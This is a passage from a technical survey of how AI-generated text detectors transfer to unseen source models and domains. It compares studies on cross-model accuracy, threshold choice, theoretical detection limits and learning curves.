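*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer between two commercial assistants, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model produced three versions of 600 BBC news articles: a light sentence-by-sentence edit, a freer rewrite, and a new article that continued a short opening. The detector, built on Longformer, an encoder for long documents, had to sort texts into four classes, the three machine versions and the human original, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

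| Detector trained on | Accuracy on GPT-4o text | Accuracy on Claude Sonnet 4 text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.0% | 97.5% |

The AUROC stayed above 0.99 in both directions. The test set had about 360 texts, so the loss on Claude text comes to 13 articles and the loss on GPT-4o text to 29. Some of these errors are probably light edits classified as heavy ones, which wouldn't count as mistakes in an ordinary human-or-machine test.

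The conditions for transfer were about as favourable as they can be, because the human articles, prompts and domain were identical and both models are assistants from the same period. The result shows that a change of developer need not reduce detection performance much by itself. Zhao and colleagues report transfer between the two models only for news, so it is unclear whether this holds for other kinds of writing.

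*C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in Chinese with more recent models. Six models produced variants of 5,000 human texts from five domains. Two are American (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four are Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus and Z.ai's GLM-5.2). Some variants are entirely machine-written. In others, the model rewrote a human text or filled gaps in one, sometimes as little as 15% of the characters. All variants count as machine text, so the detector also has to recognise partial machine involvement.

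Yang and colleagues trained two kinds of detector on text from each of six language models and tested every resulting detector on all six. AIGC-detector-zhv2 is a Chinese version of RoBERTa that its developers had already trained to detect AI-written text. IMBD first adjusts a language model to favour machine style, then scores a text by the probabilities that this model assigns. Accuracy was high when a detector was tested on the same model it was trained on, but varied widely for other pairs. The best training model for transfer depended on the detector, with GPT-5.5 the best for AIGC-detector-zhv2 and the worst for IMBD. When the detectors were trained on Kimi K2.6, accuracy dropped markedly for AIGC-detector-zhv2 but not for IMBD.

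This result suggests that no single source model makes the best training material. Sarvazyan's experiment had already suggested the same, because the training family that transferred better in English transferred worse in Spanish.

### Tests in which the human texts change too

Baidya and colleagues used two collections. One pairs human answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, on subjects including finance and medicine. The other is the set of Reddit answers with counterparts by Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral. The collections differ in both source model and human writers, so training a detector on the first and testing it on the second changes both at once. The table compares five encoders with two simpler detectors: XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and here uses about 60 measured features of style, and a small neural network that looks for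 short word patterns.

| Detector trained on ChatGPT answers | AUROC on ChatGPT collection | AUROC on Mistral collection | Accuracy on Mistral collection | Average score, human | Average score, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 79.7% | 0.41 | 0.999 |
| ELECTRA | 0.997 | 0.960 | 84.9% | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 0.958 | 88.4% | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 84.0% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
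| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 | 57.3% | 0.85 | above 0.999 |
| XGBoost on style features | 0.9996 | 0.863 | 72.5% | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Small word-pattern network | 0.9995 | 0.830 | 71.2% | 0.12 | 0.53 |

All seven detectors were nearly perfect on the collection they were trained on, and their scores there did not predict how well they would transfer. The two simple detectors matched RoBERTa on that collection but did far worse than it on others.

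The detectors also made opposite kinds of errors, although they all learned from the same examples. RoBERTa gave almost every Mistral answer a score near 1, so nearly all its errors were false positives, and it wrongly flagged about 41% of the human answers. XGBoost and the word-pattern network gave human answers low scores but missed around half the machine ones.

A new source model cannot explain RoBERTa's false positives. Most of the human writing in the training data was the same kind as in the test, since 16,153 of the ChatGPT collection's 23,363 question-and-answer pairs came from the same Reddit forum. The change of domain is therefore a weaker explanation than it first appears, although Baidya and colleagues attribute DeBERTa's similar failure to the collection's formal style. The way the two collections were gathered and cleaned may have mattered as much as their style.

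RoBERTa lost less performance in the other direction. Trained on the Mistral collection and tested on the ChatGPT one, it reached an AUROC of 0.966 and an accuracy of 90.5%. Its errors were more evenly split, with an average score of 0.11 for human answers and 0.92 for ChatGPT's.

To separate the two changes, Baidya and colleagues also tested their detectors on answers from five open models that had written none of the training text: TinyLlama, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Llama 2. They conclude that no detector in the study works reliably when both the source model and the domain are new.

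C-HAT-Bench includes a detector that other researchers had trained on the Chinese part of the ChatGPT collection. When Yang and colleagues ran it unchanged on texts that the six 2026 models had continued from a short human opening, its AUROC was 0.724. Averaged over all the kinds of machine involvement, it scored lower on questions and answers, the domain it was trained on (0.719), than on legal texts (0.759). The source models were more than three years newer than ChatGPT's first release, and much of the text was only partly machine-written, so this test can't show which of these differences lowered the scores.

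Yang and colleagues also measured the effect of domain on its own by training AIGC-detector-zhv2 on one domain at a time. A detector trained on news was 86% to 89% accurate on each of the other four domains. One trained on questions and answers averaged 79.9%, with only 61.8% on legal texts. Literature was the hardest domain to transfer to, with an average of 78.2%, but a detector trained on literature averaged 85.4% on the other domains. The choice of training domain can reduce performance as much as a change of model family did in Sarvazyan's English experiment, though the two studies use different measures.

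### Miss rates without false positive rates

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, tested a different kind of detector on text from the newer commercial models. They computed measurable features of each text, such as the number of paragraphs, the variety of grammatical patterns and how much a compression program could shrink the file. They then trained standard classifiers on the 30 most useful features, rather than fine-tuning an encoder.

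Pudasaini and colleagues used two sets of training texts, both from detection competitions held in 2025. The PAN set has about 24,000 essays, news stories and pieces of fiction, with machine texts from GPT-4o and other models. The COLING set has about 611,000 English texts from more than a dozen domains, with machine texts from GPT-4, Claude, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and others. The best classifier on the PAN set was a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. On the COLING set it was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They then tested both classifiers on text from three models released after the competitions had collected their data.

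| Tested model | Number of texts | Missed by the PAN classifier | Missed by the COLING classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The classifiers had trouble with different models. The PAN classifier missed nearly a quarter of GPT-5.2's texts and only one Gemini text, while the COLING classifier missed 42 Gemini texts and few of GPT-5.2's. This matches the Chinese results, in which the pairing of detector and source model mattered more than either alone.

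The low miss rates don't mean that transfer worked. The test contained no human texts, so it has no false positive rate, and a program that flagged everything would miss nothing. In an analysis of the COLING classifier's errors on 10,000 of the competition's test texts, Pudasaini and colleagues counted 2,753 human texts that it flagged and 967 that it let pass, a false positive rate of 74%. Such a classifier will probably flag most texts from new models too, even if its training doesn't transfer to them.

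The PAN classifier deserves more trust, because its FPR on texts from its own competition was 6.0%. If that rate held for other human writing, the classifier would catch more than 99% of the DeepSeek and Gemini texts with a moderate rate of false alarms, but still miss many GPT-5.2 texts. The rate probably would not hold, since the classifier's F1 fell from 97.3 to 76.6 when Pudasaini and colleagues tested it on the COLING texts.

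F1 for the machine class can mislead in the same way. The four classifiers trained on the COLING set scored between 78.1 and 82.8 on the PAN texts, and Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that the more varied training set may have made the detectors transfer better. But 64% of the PAN test texts were machine-written, so a program that flags every text would have an F1 of 78.4. Three of the four classifiers scored within two points of that. Macro-F1 would have revealed the problem because it also includes the F1 for the human class, which is zero for a program that flags every text.

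### Why some studies find near-perfect transfer and others a collapse

The studies differ in what they changed, in where they set the threshold and in what they measured.

| Study | Training model and tested model | Other changes | Threshold | Result on the unseen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4 | None | Fixed in advance | 93.9% accuracy over four classes |
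| Sarvazyan | BLOOM to GPT-3 line, English DeBERTa | None | Fixed in advance | Macro-F1 of 78.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | Each of six models to the other five | None | Chosen for each pair on the test texts | High for some pairs, much lower for others |
| Baidya and colleagues | ChatGPT to Mistral-7B, RoBERTa | Human texts and prompts | Fixed in advance | AUROC of 0.974, accuracy of 79.7% |
| Pudasaini and colleagues | PAN set to GPT-5.2 | No human texts in the test | Fixed in advance | 23.3% of texts missed |

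The threshold alone can turn a good result into a bad one. Yang and colleagues chose it separately for every pair of training and tested model, by looking for the value that maximises Youden's J:

J = TPR − FPR

They chose the threshold with the highest J on the labelled test texts. When half the texts are human, accuracy equals (1 + J) / 2, so this threshold also has the highest accuracy. Each of their accuracies is therefore the best that any threshold could have achieved on that test. Choosing a threshold this way requires labelled examples from the new model, which somebody checking an essay from an unknown source doesn't have. Some of their pairs transferred badly even with this advantage, which makes those failures more convincing. Their successes are harder to interpret, because the same detector might have done much worse with a threshold fixed before the test.

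The table uses a rough calculation to show how much the choice of measure matters for two of Baidya's detectors on the Mistral collection. If a detector's scores for human and machine text each follow a bell curve of the same width, the AUROC determines how far apart the curves are. That distance determines both the best possible accuracy and the TPR at an FPR of 1%. The last two columns are estimates, since real scores need not follow bell curves.

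| Detector | Measured AUROC | Measured accuracy, threshold 0.5 | Estimated accuracy, best threshold | Estimated TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.974 | 79.7% | 92% | 66% |
| DeBERTa | 0.876 | 57.3% | 79% | 24% |

Depending on the measure, the RoBERTa detector separates the classes almost perfectly, misclassifies about one text in five, or misses a third of machine texts at a tolerable false positive rate. Studies that report only AUROC will tend to find good transfer, while those that apply the old threshold to new human texts will tend to find a collapse in performance. The last column matters most for a school. Of the studies compared here, only C-HAT-Bench reports results at an FPR of 1%, and those are for detectors that Yang and colleagues ran unchanged, not for the six-model transfer test.

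The threshold does not explain all the differences in transfer loss. Sarvazyan and Zhao and colleagues both kept the domain and threshold fixed, yet Sarvazyan's DeBERTa detector, moving from BLOOM to GPT, lost about 10 points compared with one trained on GPT text, while Zhao and colleagues' Longformer detector lost less than 4 moving from GPT-4o to Claude. The two studies used different kinds of source models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are both instruction-trained assistants, and they received the same prompts about the same articles. Sarvazyan's GPT group mixed two base models with an instruction-trained one, and Antoun and colleagues had found that detectors do not transfer equally well in both directions between base and instruction-trained models. However, the detectors and texts also differed, so the comparison can't prove that the kind of model is responsible. That would require an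 experiment that varies one condition at a time, as Xia and colleagues did with prompts, models and domains.

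## Why transfer succeeds or fails

A detector can lose a point or two of performance on one unseen model and nearly all of it on another. Two explanations each fit part of the evidence. One is that sampling leaves a similar trace in text from many models, so a detector that learns the trace from one model can recognise it in others. The other is that a detector learns the style of the model it was trained on, such as which pronouns and tenses are most frequent, and fails on models that write differently. Results from learning theory also limit how well any detector can do and how much performance it can lose when the texts change.

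### The trace that sampling leaves

Top-p sampling never picks a token from the improbable end of a model's distribution, but human writers sometimes do. Suppose a model samples with p = 0.96, and each token of a human text independently has a 96% chance of being one the model could have sampled. The chance that this holds for every token in a human text of n tokens is then 0.96^n, which is 44% for 20 tokens and 1.7% for 100. It always holds for text the model sampled itself, so anyone who knew the model's probabilities could separate the two kinds of text almost perfectly at 100 tokens. The calculation somewhat overstates how well this works, because improbable tokens tend to cluster, for example in a passage full of names, which leaves more human passages without any.

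A detector rarely has the source model's probabilities, but other models' probabilities may be similar enough to reveal the trace that generation leaves in the text. All 13 models in the study by Pu and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.96, which may be one reason the study's detectors transferred well.

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people choose a token that truncated sampling would have ruled out. The researchers ran 5,261 English passages from fiction, news and Wikipedia through five open models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3, and checked whether each truncation setting would have kept the tokens people chose.

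| Sampling setting | Human tokens outside the kept set |
|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 28.7% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.9% |

The median human-written token ranks first or second among the model's predictions. The human tokens that top-k sampling would exclude are mostly in content words, such as nouns and verbs. In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models with k = 10, sampling would have excluded 42% of the tokens in content words but only 12% of those in function words such as "the" and "of".

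To find out whether this mismatch is enough for detection, Garcés Arias and colleagues had six open models write about 1.86 million texts under 59 sampling settings. They trained simple classifiers on two numbers per text. One is predictability, the average log-probability that a separate language model assigns to the tokens. The other is diversity, which is 100 times the product, for n = 2, 3 and 4, of

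distinct n-word sequences / all n-word sequences

so a text that never repeats a pair of words scores 100. When training and test texts shared the same source model, domain and sampling setting, the mean AUROC was about 0.97.

To test transfer, they then compared, for each of the six models, a classifier trained on all six with one trained on the other five, using training sets of the same size. They also trained a classifier on GPT-2 XL alone and tested it on the five newer models. The table gives the AUROC of the random forest classifiers.

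| Tested model | Trained on the tested model only | Trained on all six | Trained on the other five | Trained on GPT-2 XL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.991 | 0.963 | 0.966 | 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.956 | 0.929 | 0.935 | 0.954 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.956 | 0.927 | 0.929 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.940 | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.943 |
| Falcon 2 | 0.907 | 0.887 | 0.893 | 0.908 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.929 | – |

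The average AUROC was 0.0044 higher when training excluded the tested model. With two other types of classifier, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The classifier trained only on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, averaged 0.949 on the newer models, compared with 0.950 for classifiers trained on each of those models.

A trace could carry over between related models partly because they keep many of the same tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues compared the ten most probable tokens in GPT-2 models of different sizes. Their overlap figures imply that the two largest models share about eight of the ten, and the smallest and largest share about seven. In OpenAI's 2019 tests, detectors also lost more accuracy as the gap in model size grew.

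The experiment is strong evidence that a shared trace exists, but the conditions favoured finding one. A classifier with two inputs can learn little that is specific to one model. Each model's texts were also generated under the same settings, so the training texts covered every setting in the test. This matters because a change of sampling method alone was enough to make OpenAI's top-k detectors fail.

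Repetition may contribute as much to the trace as missing tokens do. The most detectable texts, with an AUROC of 0.997, came from beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and is prone to repetition. Garcés Arias and colleagues do not establish how much repetition and missing tokens each contribute to transfer.

They tested exclusion's role more directly with samplers that keep every token above a fixed probability. With a floor of 0.0003, such a sampler excluded 4.2% of human tokens, averaged over five models, against 8.8% for top-p with p = 0.9 in the same analysis. If exclusion makes text detectable, text from this sampler should be harder to detect. For Qwen2, the AUROC fell by 0.14 with the random forest, and less exclusion always went with a lower AUROC across all the samplers tested. For GPT-2 XL, the same floor reduced exclusion from 9.2% to 6.1%, but the AUROC rose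 by 0.011 with the random forest and fell by 0.105 with logistic regression.

Two earlier results show that truncation can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's detectors could recognise GPT-2 text sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, so machine text has other detectable traits. Hao's detectors, which also relied on predictability, did not transfer between earlier OpenAI models and o4-mini or GPT-5. No model in the truncation study is newer than 2024, so a trace shared by all its models may not appear in later ones.

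### Habits of the training model

An encoder reads the words themselves, so it can learn much more about a model than how predictable its text is. Xia and colleagues tried to identify what it learns. They fine-tuned two encoders, a multilingual RoBERTa and a small DeBERTa, on text from seven models in four domains, training a separate detector for each model and domain. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, a DeepSeek model, Solar 22B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, and the domains were scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. They then tested every detector on all seven models. For this test, they used only the plainest of their six prompts.

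Detectors trained on Qwen or Solar text did poorly on Llama text, while transfer among the other models was more stable. Some of the loss on Llama comes from its text being harder to detect, at least in question answering. There, a DeBERTa detector trained on Llama text was 88.7% accurate on Llama text, compared with 98.0% for one trained and tested on text from the smallest Qwen model. In the other three domains, the Llama-trained detector was at least 98% accurate.

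A model's ancestry does not seem to determine how well detectors transfer to it. The DeepSeek model in this study is a Llama 70B model that DeepSeek trained further on output from its reasoning model R1, yet Xia and colleagues single out only Llama as a difficult target. Later training can evidently change how a model writes enough to affect detection.

To explain the results, Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features of each set of texts. These included the share of verbs in the past tense, the frequency of particular pronouns, sentence length, readability and sentiment. For each feature f they calculated

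shift = (f(human) − f(machine)) in the training texts − (f(human) − f(machine)) in the test texts

Suppose past-tense verbs make up 5% of the words in human texts, 3% in the training model's texts and 4.5% in the tested model's texts. The gap between human and machine texts is 2 percentage points in training and 0.5 in the test, so the shift is 1.5 points. Xia and colleagues calculated the correlation between this shift and the detector's accuracy across all pairs of conditions, ignoring its sign. A value of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

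| What changed | Strongest feature, DeBERTa | Strongest feature, RoBERTa | Features still significant after correction (DeBERTa, RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | Past tense, 0.416 | Pronoun "it", 0.385 | 15, 28 |
| Domain | Passive voice, 0.296 | Passive voice, 0.287 | 0, 0 |
| Prompt | Passive voice, 0.109 | Present tense, 0.116 | 2, 3 |

The last column applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Without it, about four of the 80 features would look significant by chance alone. Habits of language are therefore measurably correlated with transfer between models, but even the strongest, past tense, accounts for only 17% of the variation in accuracy (0.416 squared). The two encoders also relied on different features, although they had learned from the same texts. The correlation for "it" was 0.385 with RoBERTa and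 0.236 with DeBERTa.

Xia and colleagues' definition of the shift may keep these correlations low. Swapping the training model and the tested model reverses the sign of the shift but not its size. If a detector loses 10 points in both directions, the two cases cancel out, so the correlation reflects only how much better transfer works in one direction than the other. A feature could therefore strongly affect transfer and still have a correlation near zero.

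Some correlations in narrower settings exceed 0.7. On reviews written by Llama under different prompts, accuracy was strongly correlated with the number of short sentences. Each correlation reported for these narrower settings is the highest of 80, calculated from only 36 pairs of prompts. The highest of 80 would often be about 0.4 even if no feature mattered, so the values above 0.7 probably reflect a real relationship, but many of the lower ones may not.

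Changing the domain reduced accuracy the most. A detector trained on scientific abstracts was as little as 57% accurate on news, while detectors trained on reviews or answers transferred to news better. Xia and colleagues link the poor transfer from abstracts to their frequent passive voice, but no single feature remained significant after the correction when the domain changed, and they conclude that broader differences between kinds of writing are probably responsible. The prompt that gave the model three human texts as examples was the hardest to transfer to or from, with accuracy of 80% to 89%.

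None of this proves that the features cause the failures, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. A model that uses the past tense more may also tell more stories, use more names and write shorter sentences, and the detector could be relying on any of these. Proof would require changing one feature in the test texts, leaving the rest alone and testing the detector again.

Differences in models' writing habits can explain some failures that a shared sampling trace cannot. David's GPT-3.5 detector missed most of o4-mini's text, and the sharpest losses in Nakajima and Mizuno's study came where a developer's models had changed their vocabulary most. Both studies used encoders, which can learn a vocabulary, unlike the two-feature classifiers that transferred so well from GPT-2.

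### How far apart human and machine text are

A third possibility is that transfer fails because newer models write so much like people that no detector could tell the difference. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text:

TV = the largest value of |P(human text is in E) − P(machine text is in E)| over all sets of texts E

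If a detector flags the texts in E, the two probabilities are its FPR and TPR. TV is therefore the largest difference between TPR and FPR that any detector could achieve. It is 0 when the two kinds of text have the same distribution and 1 when their distributions don't overlap.

It follows that TPR is at most FPR + TV, and of course at most 1. The curve of TPR against FPR therefore lies on or below a line that starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. The area under that line is the limit:

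AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2 this gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and for a TV of 0.5 it gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 1% | Best accuracy when half the texts are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 75% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% | 94.5% |

As the last row shows, catching 90% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89. Even the best detector reaches the upper limits on AUROC and TPR only for some pairs of distributions. Its AUROC can be as low as 1/2 + TV/2, which is 0.6 for a TV of 0.2.

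Sadasivan and colleagues argue that better language models imitate human text more closely, which lowers the total variation distance (TV) and makes detection harder. They could not measure the TV directly because there are too many possible texts. Instead, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group and compared the resulting sequences with human text from the web. The estimated distance shrank as the model grew from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest. But grouping tokens discards most of what distinguishes two texts, so the true distance may be much larger than the estimate. They acknowledge that estimating it from a limited number of samples is extremely difficult.

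Test results are a better check on newer models, because any detector's TPR minus its FPR estimates the minimum TV distance. David's o4-mini detector caught 98% of that model's text at an FPR of 1%, which implies a TV of at least about 0.97. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors trained on GPT-5 caught more than 93% of its rewrites under two additional prompts, which implies a TV of at least about 0.92. Detectors trained on earlier OpenAI models caught fewer than 8% of the same rewrites. The human and machine texts were easy to separate in these tests, but the older detectors relied on the wrong differences.

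These distances are specific to the texts measured. Both studies compared human writing from a few sources with output from a few prompts, and a wider range of prompts could produce text closer to human writing.

### Longer texts and repeated samples

Even a small distance need not make detection impossible, because evidence accumulates. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, made this reply to the limit above. If someone has n independent texts from the same source, such as all the posts from one account, the relevant distance is the one between collections of n texts. Unless the two distributions are identical, that distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. They show that the number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to

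(1 / TV²) × log(1 / (1 − AUROC))

so halving the distance quadruples the number required. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, sets the limit and the reply side by side. They are compatible, because the same formula for the limit applies to one text and to a collection, with a larger TV for the collection.

Suppose a phrase occurs in 55% of a model's sentences and 45% of human sentences. If nothing else differs, the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 0.1. A detector that checks one sentence for the phrase has an AUROC of 0.55. Counting the phrase over 25 independent sentences raises the AUROC to about 0.76, and over 100 to about 0.92.

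Sentences in one essay are not independent, since they share a topic and an author. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent text and find that a detector needs more of it to reach the same AUROC. A school with one essay from a student has much less text to test than a platform with hundreds of posts from an account.

Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective*, also account for machine text that resembles human text in part. If N is the total number of passages, δ the distance for one passage and α the human-like share, the distance for the whole collection is at least

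1 − 2 × exp(−N × (1 − α)² × δ² / 2)

For δ = 0.1 and fully machine-like text, 500 passages guarantee a distance of at least 0.84. If half the content is human-like, the same guarantee takes 2,000 passages.

The experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues are better evidence that detection improves with more text than of how much it improves. They estimated that the AUROC of the best possible detector rises from 58% to 97% as the unit of comparison grows from single words to six-word sequences. But they had only 500 human and 500 GPT-2 passages from each of two collections. In a sample that small, almost every six-word sequence occurs only once, so even two sets of human passages would look very different by this measure. In another test, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. If the scores followed bell curves, a second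 independent text would raise it only to about 81%, so something else probably helped, perhaps the extra training examples that pairing creates.

In one experiment, the AUROC of OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors on text from newer models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, rose from around 50% to 90% as the passages became longer. Longer passages can thus help a detector identify text from a model it was not trained on.

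But more text helps only if the detector's evidence still favors the correct label. The theory assumes an ideal detector based on the true distributions of human and machine text, whereas a transferred detector was trained on a different distribution of machine text. Suppose the new model uses the turn of phrase in only 35% of its sentences, while people still use it in 45%. A detector that counts the phrase as a sign of machine writing then has an AUROC of 0.45 on one sentence and about 0.07 on 100, so it is wrong more consistently on longer text. Dubois and colleagues saw similar reversals when they changed only the sampling settings.

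### A limit on the loss in transfer

Another result from learning theory does concern a classifier that moves from one kind of text to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on its error, which for a detector reads:

error on new texts ≤ error on the old kind of text + d/2 + λ

The term d/2 measures how much the texts have changed in ways that matter to detectors of the given type. Two such detectors may disagree more or less often on the new texts than on the old ones, and d/2 is the largest such difference over all pairs of detectors. The term λ is the lowest sum of the error rates on old and new texts that any single detector of that type could achieve. The limit is useful only if λ is small, which means that at least one detector works well on both kinds of text. If the error on the old texts is 1%, d/2 is 0.3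 and λ is 0.02, the error on the new texts is at most 33%.

The definition of d offers a reason why simple detectors can transfer well. Classifiers with two features have few ways to disagree with one another, so d tends to be small, while an encoder that reads every word can respond to many more changes. However, a large d only allows a large loss and does not cause it, and simple detectors do not always transfer better. The simple detectors of Baidya and colleagues lost more performance than most of the encoders when the texts changed.

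*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), a set of university course slides, gives a related limit with four terms: the lowest error any detector of the type could achieve on the new texts, a term that grows when there are few training examples, a term for changes in which texts count as human or machine, and twice the TV between the old and new texts. Such a limit can be very loose. Suppose half the texts are human and stay the same, and only the source model changes. The TV between the old and new collections is then half the TV between the two models' output. If a classifier can tell the two models apart with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the TV between their output is at least 0.8. The last term is then also at least 0.8, so the limit allows an error of 80% or more, which is worse than guessing. But if both models differ from human writers in the same way, a detector trained on one could still work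 perfectly on the other.

Neither version can explain why transfer often works better in one direction than the other, because TV, d and λ stay the same when you swap the old and new texts. David's o4-mini detector did much better on GPT-3.5's text than the GPT-3.5 detector did on o4-mini's. Both detectors had almost the same error on their own model's text, so Ben-David and colleagues' limit is almost the same for both.

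## How accuracy grows with the number of training examples

The limit in Tian's slides includes a term that is larger when there are fewer training examples. A learning curve shows how quickly the loss from having few examples shrinks as more are added. To draw one, researchers set aside a fixed group of test texts, train the same detector on larger and larger random subsets of the remaining texts, and plot its performance against subset size. They repeat each size several times, as David did with each training run, because the performance of a detector trained on few texts depends heavily on which texts were chosen.

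Most learning curves rise steeply and then flatten. A common description is

error(n) = floor + c / n^b

where n is the number of training texts, c and b set how large the avoidable error is at first and how fast it shrinks, and the floor is the error that would remain with unlimited text of the same kind. With a floor of 2%, c = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the error is 10% for 100 texts, 4.5% for 1,000 and 2.8% for 10,000. The first tenfold increase removes 5.5 percentage points and the second only 1.7.

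### Curves for a single source model

Sun and Cai (2026), in *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection*, measured how accuracy on text by GPT-4o changes with the number of training examples. They used 600 human passages from fiction, news, student essays and reviews. GPT-4o wrote a continuation from the first 120 tokens of each passage, and they cut the human and generated passages to the same length. Their detector uses a separate open model, without fine-tuning, to compute how probable each token is given all the preceding text, then given shorter and shorter stretches of it. A regression learns from the labelled texts how to weigh these probabilities. It has 7,344 weights, far more than it has training texts, so it needs a penalty on large weights to keep it from memorising the texts.

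For comparison, they trained a version that used only the probabilities given all the preceding text. The table gives the median AUROC over 20 random subsets of each size.

| Probabilities used | 100 labelled texts | 400 labelled texts |
|---|---|---|
| Given all the preceding text | 0.860 | 0.897 |
| Given shorter stretches as well | 0.956 | 0.978 |

Increasing the training set from 100 to 400 texts cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 4.4% to 2.2% for the fuller detector and from 14.0% to 10.3% for the restricted one. The choice of features mattered more than the amount of text, since the fuller detector did better with 100 texts than the restricted one with 400. In a separate test with 960 training texts, the restricted detector ranked 6.3% of pairs wrongly (AUROC 0.937), still more than the fuller detector's 4.4% with 100.

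Sun and Cai also proved how fast the remaining loss can shrink. Their result concerns a variant that adds products of the probabilities, and it rests on assumptions about how the features vary. The shortfall from the best AUROC that any detector could reach with the same features shrinks at least in proportion to

((1 + log n) / n)^r, with r = ν/(ν + 1) × (τ + 1)/(τ + 2)

ν is larger when a few patterns account for most of the variation in the features, and τ is larger when fewer pairs of texts are nearly tied. If ν = 2 and τ = 1, then r = 4/9, and going from 100 to 400 texts lowers this limit by about 40%. The proof assumes that training and test texts come from the same source. More text therefore brings the detector closer to the best one for the language model that produced its training texts, but that detector may not work well for another model.

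*AdaDetectGPT* (2025) describes a detector that has much less to learn, because it starts from the zero-shot detector Fast-DetectGPT and fits a function that reshapes the token probabilities Fast-DetectGPT relies on. With 100 human and 100 machine texts for fitting, the new detector was more accurate than Fast-DetectGPT, and its lead was larger with more text. When Sun and Cai ran both detectors on their GPT-4o passages, the new detector's AUROC was equal to Fast-DetectGPT's or up to 0.019 lower with each of five scoring models. A change of domain may be the reason, since in their tests on two other source models, Sun and Cai fitted the function for each domain on text from the other three.

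A learning curve can also be flat from the start. In *iTAG*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 write paragraphs describing prescribed causes and effects, to test programs that extract causal relations from text. To check whether these paragraphs could pass for real ones, they trained four detectors to tell them from clinical notes, financial documents and court cases. They did the same with paragraphs assembled from sentence templates written by hand. Half of the training texts were real, and they trained each detector three times at each training-set size. The table gives two of the detectors' average F1 for the machine class on 500 test texts. The other two had similar curves.

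| Detector and machine text | 100 texts | 200 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, Claude paragraphs | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| RoBERTa, Claude paragraphs | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| fastText, sentence patterns | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| RoBERTa, sentence patterns | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Fifty examples of the sentence patterns were enough because the patterns repeat. For the Claude paragraphs, 1,000 examples were no better than 50, and a program that flags every text would have scored 0.67. This is surprising because other studies' RoBERTa detectors caught nearly all the text from the model they were trained on. It may mean that the paragraphs are close to the real documents, or that these detectors missed a difference that others would find. The curve would look the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues describe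 samples of only 500 real texts per field, so the largest training sets, with 1,000 real texts each, must have included other texts or reused some.

### Training text that comes mostly from another model

Few curves show how accuracy changes when little or none of a detector's training text comes from the language model whose output it is tested on. An early one appears in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019). They trained a language model, Grover, on 120 gigabytes of news articles. It could write a whole article from a headline and other details, and they turned it into a detector by adding a classification layer.

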